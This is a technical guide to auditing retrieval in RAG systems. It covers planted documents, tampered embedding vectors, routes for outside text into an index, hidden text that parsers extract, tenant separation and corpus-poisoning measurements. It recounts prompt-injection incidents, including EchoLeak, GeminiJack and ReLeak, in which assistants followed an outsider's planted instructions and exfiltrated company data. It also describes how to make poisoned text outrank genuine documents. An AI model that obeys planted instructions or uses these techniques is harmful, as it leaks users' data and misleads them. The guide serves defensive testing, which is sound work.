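# Auditing retrieval in RAG systems: outside influence on retrieved documents and the integrity of embeddings

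## How a RAG system chooses documents and who can affect the choice

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from a collection of documents instead of from its training alone. For each question, software searches the collection (the corpus), picks a few passages and passes them to the model along with the question. Companies use RAG systems for help desks and internal search, largely because replacing a document is far cheaper than retraining a model. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) names Google's AI Overviews as a public example.

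A model that answers from retrieved passages tends to repeat what is in them, so anyone who can affect which passages are retrieved can affect the answer without changing the model or the question. An audit of retrieval therefore tests whether someone outside the organisation can get text into the corpus and into the search results, and whether the stored embeddings used for ranking still represent their text.

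### One document and one question

Imagine a company with an assistant for its staff. The travel policy, a PDF, contains the sentence "Employees may claim 45 euros a day for meals during business travel." An employee asks, "How much can I spend on food on a work trip?"

Most of the work on the document happens long before the question. First a parser extracts plain text from the PDF. This step sounds dull, but here the text that people see and the text that the system stores can already part ways, because many parsers pick up every character in a file, visible or not. One scenario in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* is a job applicant whose CV carries an instruction in white letters on a white background, telling the model to recommend the candidate. The screening system stores the hidden sentence with the rest, and the model later follows it.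 (OWASP is a nonprofit foundation for software security; the entry belongs to its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models.)

Next, the software cuts the text into chunks, which the system indexes and retrieves as single units. A chunk is commonly a few hundred words long, and neighboring chunks often overlap so that a sentence at the cut stays whole in at least one of them. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, or vector, which is a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. The model gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so the vectors for the employee's question and the policy sentence should be close together even though the two share no significant words.

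Finally, the pipeline writes a record to a vector database. The record holds an identifier, the vector, the text of the chunk and usually some metadata, such as the source and who may read it. Typically, the database receives the vector already computed and never checks it against the text, and the record contains nothing to confirm that the vector was computed from that text.

When the employee asks the question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, and the retriever ranks the stored chunks by their similarity to that vector. Many systems then send the best few dozen chunks to a reranker, a second model that processes the question and each chunk's text together and reorders the chunks. Reranking is slower, so it is used only on this shortlist. The k highest-ranked chunks, called the top-k, go into the prompt with an instruction to answer from them. If k is 5 and the meals chunk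 ranks sixth, the language model never receives the figure of 45 euros, and using a more capable model would not help.

### How the ranking works

A dense retriever, meaning one that ranks by vectors, usually scores a chunk by cosine similarity. For a query vector q and a chunk vector d:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the result depend only on their directions. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

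Two dimensions are enough to see what matters. Real vectors have many more, but the angle between any two of them is still a single number. Let the query point along the horizontal axis, at (1, 0). The gold document, which is the document that correctly answers a test query, is here the chunk with the current meal allowance. Its vector lies 20 degrees from the query, at (0.940, 0.342). The nearest competitor is a chunk from an old policy, still in the corpus, which sets the allowance at 30 euros. It lies at 25 degrees, at (0.906, 0.423). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine is just the sum of products:

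- gold document: 1 × 0.940 + 0 × 0.342 = 0.940
- competitor: 1 × 0.906 + 0 × 0.423 = 0.906

The gold document has an angular margin of 5 degrees, meaning its vector is 5 degrees closer to the query's than the nearest competitor's is. Degrees are a better unit for this margin than differences in cosine, because the cosine changes very little at small angles. Going from 0 to 5 degrees lowers the cosine by less than 0.004, compared with about 0.03 for going from 20 to 25 degrees.

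If k is 1, the employee gets the answer 45 euros. If k is 2, the language model receives both chunks and has to determine which policy is in force.

Older search engines rank documents by the words they share with the query, and many RAG systems still do this alongside vector search. The standard method, BM25, scores each chunk by the query words it contains. It gives rare words more weight, counts each repetition of a word for less than the one before, and discounts long chunks, which would otherwise score higher just because they contain more words. BM25 would do badly on the employee's question because the policy uses the word "meals" and the question uses "food". It would do very well on a question about form TR-114, a kind of query that dense retrieval often handles poorly.

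A hybrid retriever combines the two rankings. Some take a weighted sum of the scores, and others use only the positions. A common position-based rule scores each chunk by adding 1/(60 + rank) from each list, so a chunk that does fairly well in both lists can rank above one that comes first in only one. For example, a chunk that comes first by vectors and tenth by words gets 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307, while a chunk that comes third in both lists gets 2/63, or 0.0317.

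### Two kinds of interference

Someone who wants the assistant to give a wrong allowance could write a page that begins "How much can I spend on food on a work trip? The allowance is 90 euros a day" and get it into the corpus. This is a planted document, meaning one that an attacker, or an auditor imitating an attacker, adds so that the retriever will pick it. Because the page echoes the question, its vector might land 10 degrees from the query, with a cosine of 0.985, well ahead of the gold document. The problem is entirely in the page's text, which the embedding model has represented correctly.

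The other way is to change the stored vectors without changing the text. Turning the gold document's vector 6 degrees further from the query, to 26 degrees, lowers its cosine to 0.899, below the competitor's 0.906. Turning the competitor's vector 6 degrees towards the query instead, to 19 degrees, raises its cosine to 0.946, above the gold document's 0.940. With k at 1, the assistant quotes 30 euros in both cases. Neither change adds a false document to the corpus, since both chunks are genuine company text and one is merely out of date. A turn slightly larger than the 5-degree margin is enough, and a turn that small may pass an integrity check with a loose tolerance (the difference between a stored vector and a recomputed one that the check accepts).

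Reading the text can reveal the planted page but not the tampering. Human reviewers, keyword filters and classifiers trained to spot malicious instructions all examine the text of the chunk. Tampering leaves that text unchanged, so any check that uses only the text must give the same result before and after. To catch the planted page, a reviewer would have to know that 90 euros is wrong and read the parser's output, since the PDF on the screen may hide part of the text.

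Likewise, a check for tampered vectors misses the planted page. In this check, an auditor embeds the stored text again and compares the result with the stored vector, and for the planted page the two match exactly. An organisation that runs only one of the two checks can therefore miss the other kind of attack.

The two kinds of interference also affect the rest of the pipeline differently. BM25 and rerankers work from text, so a page that repeats the question's words can rank higher with them too, while an altered vector changes only the dense ranking. A reranker may even return the gold document to the top after tampering, unless the altered vector has pushed it off the shortlist.

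### What OWASP recommends

Published guidance covers the text better than the vectors. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's 2025 entry, LLM08, lists five risks: unauthorised access, leaks between users who share a database, the recovery of source text from embeddings, data poisoning, and unwanted changes in how the model answers. It recommends access controls that partition the vector database, validation of incoming data, regular audits of the knowledge base for hidden codes and poisoning, review and tagging of combined datasets, and immutable logs of retrieval activity. None of these measures involves recomputing a vector and comparing it with the stored one. The entry is reportedly LLM09 in the project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which came out on August 3. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists it ninth, and the security vendor Invicti gives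 the new number and describes the scope as unchanged. The announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) does not print the ranking, but it places excessive agency third, which matches SC Media's order. Auditors who want to cite the number should still take it from the list itself.

OWASP's AI Testing Guide, a separate project, does have a test for embedding manipulation, AITG-APP-08. It is one of 32 test files in OWASP's repository, and OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project. A paraphrase by the GitHub user mastepanoski, in *owasp-ai-testing*, lists five steps for the test: inject content written to match target queries, try to get past similarity thresholds, try to put malicious embeddings in the store, test the metadata filters, and verify access controls on vector operations. These steps would cover both kinds of interference. The remedies in the paraphrase (validation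 before embedding, access control, filters and thresholds, monitoring of retrieval patterns) again leave out recomputation. The paraphrase is slightly careless, giving the number of tests as 44 when the repository has 32, so it is a poor basis for judging OWASP's own wording.

### Levels of access

How a person can interfere with retrieval depends on what they can change. Someone who can edit a wiki page that the system indexes supplies the text, and the pipeline computes the vector, whereas someone who can write to the index supplies the vector too. The term "write access", common in security documents, could describe either case, so "writer" below means only a person or process with permission to store chunks or vectors in the index.

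| Who | What they can change | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Text that the system may pick up, such as a web page or a job application | Can outside text enter the corpus and reach the top-k for questions that users really ask? |
| Ordinary user or tenant | Their own uploads and edits in a shared system | Do one account's documents turn up in another account's results? |
| Writer | Chunks and vectors that go into the index | Does each stored vector match a fresh embedding of the text beside it? |
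| Publisher of precomputed vectors | Vectors in a dataset that the operator downloads | Which model made these vectors, from which text, and has anyone altered them since? |
| Holder of database credentials | Any record, at any time | Would evidence kept outside the database expose the change? |

An outsider cannot change the retriever, the index or the user's query, and can influence retrieval only by getting text into the corpus. This is the weakest position in the table, but it is open to the most people, including almost anyone if the corpus takes in public web pages. The ways text enters the corpus differ greatly between systems, so an audit has to trace each one.

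Ordinary users can also influence retrieval through text, but they already have access to the system. When several tenants (customers) share one database, often only a metadata filter applied to each query separates them, and a missing filter exposes all of them. The security firm AppSec Labs describes a test for influence across accounts. The tester plants a document that is plausibly relevant to a common question and contains an instruction, asks the question from a second account, and checks whether the system retrieves the document and whether the model follows the instruction. This requires write access to an indexed source (such as permission to edit a wiki page), the second account, an index that the operator can rebuild, and the operator's consent to planting the document. AppSec Labs rates the test as manual because it involves two users and an indexing cycle. In an audit, a harmless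 marker phrase can replace the instruction.

The writer and the roles below it can change the vectors themselves. The writer is often an ingestion job rather than a person, and its service account may have broader rights than anyone remembers granting. Embedding a large corpus takes time and money, so an operator may download a public dataset that already includes the vectors. The publisher of that dataset then determines the numbers that the retriever compares. Because the publisher has no account on the operator's system, they would usually be considered an outsider, and an access review of the database would miss them.

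Someone with database credentials can overwrite or delete records long after ingestion, or alter the metadata that decides who may see them. An altered vector is harder to detect than rewritten text, which a reader may notice and a comparison with the source document will reveal. Neither check detects a changed vector, because the text stays the same. The immutable retrieval logs that OWASP recommends would record the odd results, but not who changed the vector or when. To catch the change, the operator needs a reference copy, a signature or a log of writes stored where the same credentials don't give access.

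## Tracing how outside text enters the index

An outsider without an account can sometimes add text to the documents that a company's assistant retrieves by emailing one employee. Auditors therefore start by listing every route by which outside text can enter the index, then send a harmless document along each one to see how far it gets.

### Incidents in deployed assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's mail and files. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw they named EchoLeak, which an attacker could exploit by sending an ordinary email from outside the company. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attacker could extract any data in Copilot's context without the employee having to do anything in particular. Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot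 ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and cites Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw.

Noma Security found a similar weakness in Google's Gemini Enterprise in June 2025 and named it GeminiJack. An outsider could put text in a shared document, a calendar event or an email. An employee's routine search then retrieved that text, and the assistant collected company data and sent it to the outsider's server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* describes the fix as a change in how Gemini Enterprise and a related product, Vertex AI Search, work with their retrieval and indexing systems. Google also separated the two products completely.

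On December 3, 2026, the former Aim Labs team, now at Cato Networks, published ReLeak, which again used email as the route into Copilot. The team found three ways to get an employee's emails, documents and financial data out of Copilot, all starting with an email the employee never had to open. Microsoft patched them between September and November 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

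Security firms demonstrated all three attacks, so the cases prove that the routes existed but not how often criminals use them. Microsoft patched Copilot after EchoLeak in 2025, but ReLeak showed that an outsider's email could still reach it in 2026. Microsoft could hardly have closed that route, since people want an assistant that can answer questions about their mail. An open route is often a normal part of the product, and the audit should record it as open even when the vendor has fixed every known way of abusing it.

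### Listing the routes

For each route, the auditor records who can write to it, what review happens before indexing, and whose queries can retrieve the indexed text. The entries below are typical starting assumptions, which the auditor should replace with what the system does.

| Route | Who can write | Review before indexing | Whose queries can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawled web pages | Site owners, and anyone who can post a comment or review there | Usually only a list of permitted sites | All users |
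| Public wikis | Anyone with an account, sometimes anyone at all | Volunteers, often after the edit is live | All users |
| Uploads | Job applicants, suppliers, customers | Staff look at some files on screen | The team that handles the files, sometimes all staff |
| Support tickets | Anyone who knows the support address | An agent reads the ticket in order to answer it | Support staff, and customers if the system indexes solved tickets |
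| Incoming email and calendar invitations | Anyone who knows an employee's address | Spam and malware filters | The recipient, or everyone who shares the mailbox |
| Shared drives | Staff, and guests with editing rights | Often none after the first sharing | Everyone with access to the folder |
| Third-party feeds | The supplier, and the supplier's own sources | Format checks | All users |
| Saved conversations | The user, and the author of any text that the assistant processed during the conversation | Usually none | The same user later, or others if they share the assistant's memory |

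A route into the index belongs on the list even if it accepts only one short edit. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) assume an attacker who can add a single passage of at most 100 words and knows nothing about the retriever or the rest of the corpus. Their examples are an edited paragraph on a public page, one newly indexed page and one changed entry in an internal knowledge base.

Calendars are easy to overlook as a source of outside text because few people think of them as documents. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Gemini followed an outsider's instructions and wrote summaries of private meetings into a new calendar event, which the outsider could read in some company configurations. Google has since mitigated the flaw.

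Saved conversations are harder to assess because the effect can come much later. In an interview for *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia describes a false fact that someone plants once and the assistant recalls weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. The people who can write to the index by this route include anyone whose web page a user once asked the assistant to summarise.

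The last column depends heavily on configuration. Noma Security explained that in Gemini Enterprise, an administrator chooses the data sources in advance, and the system keeps access to them for all user queries. A single setting can therefore determine which outsiders can write to the corpus and which employees will receive their text.

The index itself is a better source for tracing how text enters it than interviews and architecture diagrams, which show only the routes people remember. The auditor can group the stored chunks by their source field, count them, and match each group to a known connector or scheduled job. Chunks with an empty or unfamiliar source suggest a route that nobody has listed. The auditor can also look for service accounts that have permission to write to the index but have no chunks attributed to them, since such an account may belong to a job that runs only once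 a quarter.

Some outside text enters the index through employees. For example, a customer emails a PDF, an employee saves it to a shared drive, and the drive's connector indexes it with the employee as its author. The inventory would classify that file as internal. Finding such paths requires asking staff what they do with the material they receive, then testing each path from end to end.

### Following a canary document

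A canary document is a harmless planted document with a unique marker, which the auditor uses to trace how text enters and moves through the system. For the company with the travel assistant, one might read: "The bicycle scheme at the Tarnwell depot opens at 7.40. Reference qavolimtek." The depot doesn't exist, so no employee will ask about it by accident, and no genuine document competes with the canary when the auditor asks. The canary therefore tests only whether planted text can enter the index. Measuring how often a planted document outranks genuine ones requires a separate test.

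The marker should be one invented word made only of letters, since some search software splits words at hyphens and digits. Each route needs a different marker so the auditor can tell which route a chunk came from. Each paragraph of a longer canary also needs its own marker, so the auditor can tell whether a deletion removed some chunks and left others.

The procedure, for each route:

1. Search the index for the marker and ask the test question. Neither should return anything yet.
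2. Submit the canary with an outsider's permissions, for example from a private email account or a free customer account, and note the time. A staff account will not do, because mail filters and connectors often treat internal senders differently.
3. Look for the marker in the parser's output.
4. Look for it in the index by searching the stored text directly. Count the chunks, and copy down the source, owner and access fields.
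5. Ask the test question from an ordinary user's account and read the top-k in the retrieval log. The assistant's answer is weaker evidence, since the language model may receive the canary and leave the marker out.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at fixed intervals until the marker appears or two full indexing cycles have passed.
7. Delete the canary at its source, as the outsider would, and repeat the checks until every chunk and cached copy has gone.

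The point where the marker disappears helps identify what stopped it. If the marker is in the parser's output but not in the index, a filter, a duplicate check or a failed job kept it out. If it is in the index but not in the top-k results, the cause is either the ranking or a permission filter, and running the same query from an account with full access will usually show which.

Indexing time needs to be reported as a range. If the auditor sends the email at 9:00, finds nothing at 9:45 and finds the chunk at 10:00, indexing took between 45 and 60 minutes. The delay between a change to the source and the removal of the old text from the index matters at least as much. If a crawler visits weekly, someone can change a public page shortly before the visit and restore it shortly afterwards. Anyone who checks the page later that week will see the correct text, while the index keeps the false version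 until the next crawl.

Deletion is the step auditors most easily get wrong, because a RAG system keeps copies of a document's content outside the vector database. A hybrid retriever also has a word index, and the parser may save its output. The system may also have a cache of answers. Cisco's *Securing Vector Databases* describes such a cache, which stores the language model's recent outputs for reuse on common questions. The system can therefore return an answer based on a document after that document has been deleted.

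To test the cache, the auditor asks the question before deleting the canary, so that there is an answer to store, and asks it again afterwards in the same words. If the marker comes back while the retrieval log shows no matching chunk, the likely source is a cache or a saved conversation. Inspecting the cache directly is safer than trying to bypass it by rewording the question, because some caches match questions by similarity. Backups and immutable logs keep the marker by design, so the report should list them with their retention periods instead of counting them as failures.

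### Comparing the page with the extracted text

The text that a parser extracts can differ from the page that a reviewer approves. The best-known cause is white text on a white background. *PhantomLint* (2025) lists others in PDF files and web pages, including hidden layers, text outside the visible area of the page, text under an image and text with zero opacity. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) adds fonts that display a different character from the one stored in the file, and HTML comments, which browsers don't display.

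The text extracted from an Office file can differ from what a reader sees. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) put unique markers in many locations inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, ran ten widely used extractors on them and searched the output for the markers. In 19 kinds of location, at least one extractor emitted text that a reader doesn't see in the default view, such as hidden rows, speaker notes and text beyond the edge of a slide. In another 12, at least one dropped text that the reader does see. Li also dumped the raw text of every part of each file, which made it possible to distinguish markers that an extractor had dropped from markers that were never in the file. An auditor can use this method almost unchanged.

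Dropped text matters because it can contain the limits on a claim. One of Li's examples is a manual that gives the maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, in its footer. If the parser skips footers, no retriever can find that limit, and the assistant may leave it out even if every sentence it quotes from the manual is accurate.

Other differences involve no hidden text. Li stored 1,000,000 in a spreadsheet cell whose number format displays it as $1,000, a common way to show figures in thousands. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors emitted 1,000,000. On a test slide, four of the five PowerPoint extractors did not put the text boxes in the order a reader would follow, which in a contract can swap the two parties. A comparison that only checks whether the same words occur in both versions would miss the swap, so slides also need a check of word order.

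The choice of parser strongly affects how much hidden text enters the index, particularly from Word files. In *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built test files with one marker that Microsoft Office displays and another that it doesn't. They confirmed with a screenshot what a user would see, then ran 13 extraction tools on the files. Of the eight Word constructions in their final set, python-docx extracted the hidden marker from one and markitdown from six. But python-docx is still not a safe choice, because Li found that it also drops six kinds of visible text, including headers, footers and footnotes. Replacing a parser to get better coverage can bring in hidden text that the old one skipped.

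Changing the language model has much less effect than changing the software that reads the document. Liu and colleagues ran three Claude models of different sizes through the same document-reading software, and all three repeated the undisplayed content for the same 16 of 21 constructions. By contrast, submitting files to the same advertised model, GLM 5.2, in two different ways produced different results for five constructions. The parser's version may also matter. The pandoc converter in the researchers' test extracted a text box placed off the page, while Claude's software, which also uses pandoc, never exposed it. The auditor should therefore test the parser that the company has installed, with its actual settings, and take the extracted text from the index instead of running the parser again on a laptop.

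The first of two exercises uses a set of test files, one for each hiding place, each containing a visible marker and a hidden one. A hidden marker in the index is a finding. A missing visible marker is also a finding, and it means the hidden marker may be absent only because the whole file failed to load. For web content, the test pipeline in the *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* benchmark (2026) can switch the removal of hidden elements and the normalisation of Unicode characters on and off separately. Running the files under each setting shows which step removes which marker. Normalisation should have its own test file, because NFKC, the standard form this pipeline uses, does not turn a Cyrillic "а" into the Latin letter that looks identical.

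The second exercise covers documents already in the corpus. The auditor renders a sample as images, reads them with text-recognition software and compares the result with the stored chunks, looking for text that appears in only one of the two. Many of the differences will be innocent. In 2,229 government and open-data files, Li found speaker notes in 71% of presentations and number formats that materially changed a value in 7% of spreadsheets. Of the Word documents, 56% had footers and 7% had hidden text. A rule that flags every file with such features would flag most of the corpus, so the auditor should look for differences that would change an answer, such as in an amount, a date or the word "not".

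Li estimates that rendering a document and reading it with a vision model costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting its text. Li's tool, Prism, uses the file's markup to work out most of what Office would display, in about half a millisecond per document, and renders only the cases that the markup doesn't settle. Prism handles only Office files, so PDFs and web pages would still need the image comparison.

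### Testing separation between tenants

When several customers share an index, a canary from customer A should never appear in customer B's results. The two-account test from AppSec Labs covers the basic case, but a hybrid retriever needs it twice, because word search and vector search are separate operations and a developer can add the customer filter to one and forget the other. Asking for the invented word tests the word search, and asking the natural question tests the vector search. As before, the retrieval log is better evidence than the answer.

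Whether the system applies permissions before or after the search also matters. If it filters first, the retriever ranks only the chunks that the user may read. If it filters afterwards, the retriever ranks everyone's chunks and the software removes the forbidden ones. Suppose the retriever returns the five best chunks and four belong to other customers. The user gets only one chunk, even if their own company has ten more that would have helped.

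If a system filters results by customer only after retrieving the top-ranked chunks, one customer can affect another's answers without any text crossing over. Customer A could upload many pages about a common question and fill the top ranks, leaving customer B with few or no results. A test that only searches B's results for A's marker would miss this. The auditor should also count how many chunks B receives before and after A uploads a batch of canaries. A drop suggests late filtering. Retrieving more candidates before the filter reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

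Permissions can also be out of date. Many systems copy access rights from the source when they index a document and then rely on the copy. Microsoft compared several assistants on SharePoint files in May 2026 and noted that the sync connectors of ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise apply permissions from the last synchronisation. Microsoft sells a competing product, so an auditor should confirm this on the system being audited. An auditor can test for outdated permissions by letting a second account retrieve a canary, revoking that account's access at the source, and repeating the query until the canary disappears.

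Separating customers within the index is not enough if they share other services. In September 2026, TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reported that Check Point Research had passed data between two ChatGPT accounts. The accounts' containers (the isolated environments in which the assistant runs code) could not contact each other, but they could all read and write notes on an internal service for software packages. The researchers used this service to deliver instructions to one account's assistant and pass that user's emails to another account. OpenAI has closed the path. The attack did not involve a document index, so even a perfect customer filter would not have prevented it. A tenant test should therefore also plant markers in shared caches, file stores and logs, wherever the operator's diagram shows two customers using the same component.

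### Interpreting a negative result

If a canary never reaches the index, the result applies only to the route, file type and account tested, under that day's configuration. Even many clean results provide no evidence about a route that wasn't tested. The report should list every route the auditor identified, with a separate status for those that couldn't be tested, such as a feed whose supplier refused permission.

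A canary can also fail to arrive because the test runs on a staging copy, where operators often switch off the live mail and third-party connectors that run in production. Auditors can check for this by sending a second, ordinary document by the same route. If neither document arrives, the route is not working and the test is inconclusive.

Repeated tests matter where the outcome varies. Most outcomes that Liu and colleagues recorded through programming interfaces were stable, with 98.3% of the combinations of document and service giving the same verdict in all ten trials. For three constructions, however, GPT-5.5 exposed the planted content in only four to six of a hundred runs. At a rate of 5%, if the runs are independent, the chance of missing the problem in n submissions is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. Few auditors will submit 59 copies of every document, but submitting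 several copies on different days is reasonable for any route with a filter that sometimes lets planted content through.

The canary's content also limits what the test can show. A harmless message about a bicycle scheme may pass a filter that would stop a malicious one, and an invented word may trigger a spam filter that would let a fluent false statement through. If a filter blocks the canary, the auditor should find the rule responsible and resubmit the text in plainer wording before marking the route as closed.

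## Measuring whether a planted document is retrieved

A planted document can affect an answer only if it outranks enough of the company's own documents to reach the top-k, and arbitrary text rarely does. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took 100 ordinary questions from each of 11 public test collections and added one document with a malicious instruction for each question. That document never appeared in the top five. When they put the question in front of the instruction, the document did appear, although on a collection of long arguments it did so for only about 20% of questions.

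A useful experiment needs realistic questions, a baseline without planted text, and several versions of the planted document that differ in one respect at a time. An auditor who plants only one arbitrary page learns very little if it is never retrieved.

### Queries and gold documents

The best source of queries is the system's own log, with personal data removed. The auditor should decide in advance whether to sample from all log entries or from a list of distinct questions. A random sample of all entries estimates the share of questions asked that retrieve the planted document, because a common question will probably be drawn several times. A sample of distinct questions gives a question that one employee asked once the same weight as one that everybody asks. If the system is new and has no log, staff can write the questions, preferably before they look at the documents. People who have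 just read a policy tend to reuse its words, which makes retrieval look better than it is.

Someone who knows the material then marks the gold documents for each query. These labels are never complete, so a correct chunk that nobody marked will count as missing evidence. A simple remedy is to run the queries on the clean index and have the same person judge every chunk in the top ten.

Real questions with no good answer in the corpus belong in the sample, but as a separate group, because a planted document faces the least competition there. Chang and colleagues measure this competition as the similarity between the query and the k-th ranked clean document, the score a planted document has to beat. On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, this score averaged 0.82 for the questions where their strongest planted documents failed and 0.75 where they succeeded. An auditor can calculate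 it for every query before planting anything, then look first at the queries with the lowest scores.

The test index should hold the full corpus. *SilentRetrieval* tested collections of different sizes drawn from the same source, and planted documents reached the top ten less often overall as the collection grew. <br>

*SilentRetrieval* (2026) bases its result on one planted document for each of 3,452 questions. Chang and colleagues found no link between collection size and exposure across their 11 collections, but those collections cover different subjects. A planted document competes mainly with passages on the same subject, so adding a few hundred of those may reduce its exposure more than adding a million on other subjects. A reduced staging copy leaves out some of these competing passages, so it tends to overstate exposure.

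### Planting documents and controls

For the travel assistant, a planted document might read: "How much can I spend on food on a work trip? The bicycle scheme at the Tarnwell depot opens at 7.40." It repeats the question and adds a harmless sentence, to which the auditor appends a unique marker. The procedure is:

1. Run every query on the clean index and save the best 100 chunks with their scores. Run the queries again to see whether the ranking changes by itself.
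2. Write the planted documents and the controls, matched in length.
3. Add them through the normal ingestion route, so that the parser and the chunking treat them like any other outside text.
4. Run the same queries with the same settings and save the rankings.
5. Remove everything and repeat the clean run, to confirm that the index is back to its earlier state.

Three controls are worth running. The first is a document that contains only the question, which shows how much the wording alone affects retrieval. The second combines the question with a passage from an unrelated company file, which shows whether the added sentence matters. The third is a harmless text on the same subject without the question's wording, which shows whether an outsider could get a document retrieved just by writing about the topic.

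Published baselines for that last control differ. Ben-Tov and Sharif added single passages to MS MARCO and tested nine embedding models. The passages never reached the top ten without the question's wording, but with it they did so for 31% to 96% of questions, depending on the model. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) added five texts per question and counted how many of the top five places they took. On Natural Questions, a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, the texts took 96% of those places when they began with the question and 48% when they did not.

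The texts that failed completely were toxic statements unrelated to the question, while those in *PoisonedRAG* were false answers to it and so already on topic. That experiment also used Contriever, an embedding model that Ben-Tov and Sharif found unusually easy to influence. Text without the question's wording is therefore a weak threat only when it is off topic, and an auditor who uses off-topic text as a control will overestimate how much the wording matters.

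The auditor then varies the number of documents per query, the amount of the question's wording that they contain, and the number of queries targeted at once. These are changed one at a time, because otherwise the auditor can't tell which change affected the result. Testing each query separately would mean adding and removing documents hundreds of times. For dense retrieval, the auditor can instead plant the documents for all queries together, retrieve a long list for each query, and delete from it the documents planted for other queries. The remaining documents are in the same order as in a separate test, provided that the list is long enough and the search is exact, because each chunk's similarity to the query doesn't depend on the other chunks. With BM25 this method is only approximate, because the extra documents change how rare each word is.

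### Four measures and nDCG

For a query q, let T(q) be the top-k, A(q) the documents planted for that query, A all planted documents, and G(q) the gold documents. The symbol ∩ means "the documents in both sets", and ∅ is the empty set. Each measure is the share of queries that meet a condition:

- Target exposure: T(q) ∩ A(q) ≠ ∅. A document planted for this query is in the top-k.
- Exposure to any planted document: T(q) ∩ A ≠ ∅. This includes documents planted for other queries.
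- Evidence availability: T(q) ∩ G(q) ≠ ∅. At least one gold document is in the top-k.
- Safe retrieval: T(q) ∩ G(q) ≠ ∅ and T(q) ∩ A = ∅. There is evidence and nothing planted.

These definitions come from *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which sets k at 10. Safe retrieval is a strict measure. If the current meal policy ranks second behind a planted page, the query fails, even though the language model may well give the right answer. The measure is also below 100% on a clean index, because a retriever misses some gold documents.

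Research papers usually also report nDCG@10, which measures how near the top the gold documents are. Each gold document in the top ten receives credit, with less credit further down. The score is the sum of these credits divided by the largest sum possible under any ordering, so it ranges from 0 to 1. With a single gold document, the score is 1 if it comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, 0.36 if it comes sixth, and 0 if it is outside the top ten.

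Suppose five planted documents push a gold document from first place to sixth. nDCG falls from 1 to 0.36, but the language model still receives the gold document if k is 10. The auditor therefore needs to know both nDCG and whether the gold document is in the top k.

### Results when the outsider knows the question

Sung and colleagues ran this experiment on 623 queries from two public collections. SciFact has 5,183 scientific documents and 300 test queries, and NFCorpus has 3,633 health documents and 323 queries. For each query, they planted five documents that contained the full question followed by a malicious instruction from a public benchmark. They tested one query at a time, so the planted documents made up 0.10% of SciFact and 0.14% of NFCorpus.

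They used BM25, latent semantic analysis (LSA), a hybrid of the two, and BGE-small, a modern embedding model with 33 million parameters. LSA is a method from 1990 that derives vectors from the words that documents share.

| Collection | Retriever | nDCG@10, clean | nDCG@10, planted | Target exposure | Evidence available, clean | Evidence available, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | BM25 | 0.662 | 0.255 | 100% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
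| SciFact | LSA | 0.295 | 0.119 | 100% | 45.3% | 36.7% |
| SciFact | Hybrid | 0.465 | 0.183 | 100% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| SciFact | BGE-small | 0.713 | 0.271 | 100% | Not reported | Not reported |
| NFCorpus | BM25 | 0.308 | 0.181 | 87.6% | 67.8% | 61.9% |
| NFCorpus | LSA | 0.221 | 0.131 | 82.4% | 56.3% | 49.8% |
| NFCorpus | Hybrid | 0.267 | 0.160 | 91.0% | 62.2% | 55.1% |
| NFCorpus | BGE-small | 0.345 | 0.205 | 98.8% | Not reported | Not reported |

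An outsider who knows the exact question can almost always get a document into the top ten. The hybrid figures need some caution because they come from combining BM25 with LSA, which is weak enough that the hybrid does worse than BM25 alone on the clean SciFact index. Most companies instead combine BM25 with a modern embedding model. BGE-small is closer to what an auditor will encounter, and it was no harder to influence.

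Most of the large fall in nDCG on SciFact comes from gold documents moving down the ranking. Most SciFact queries have one gold document, and moving it from first place to sixth would leave 36% of the score. BM25 kept 39% of its score. In the same test, the share of queries with evidence in the top ten fell by only six percentage points.

Planting one document per query gave nearly the same exposure as planting five. With the hybrid retriever, a single planted document gave 100% exposure on SciFact and 88.9% on NFCorpus. Extra documents mainly pushed genuine ones down. On SciFact, evidence availability fell from 64.7% with one planted document to 59.3% with three and 54.7% with five. An audit can therefore use one document per query if it only tests whether outside text is retrieved, but it needs several to measure the loss of evidence.

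The controls show that the planted documents lowered nDCG mostly because they contained the question's wording. On SciFact, documents that contained only the question lowered BM25's nDCG exactly as much as those with the instruction added. On NFCorpus, adding the instruction made the planted documents less damaging to the vector rankings. BGE-small's nDCG was 0.137 with the question alone and 0.205 with the instruction added. Longer text dilutes the question, especially when the question is only two or three words.

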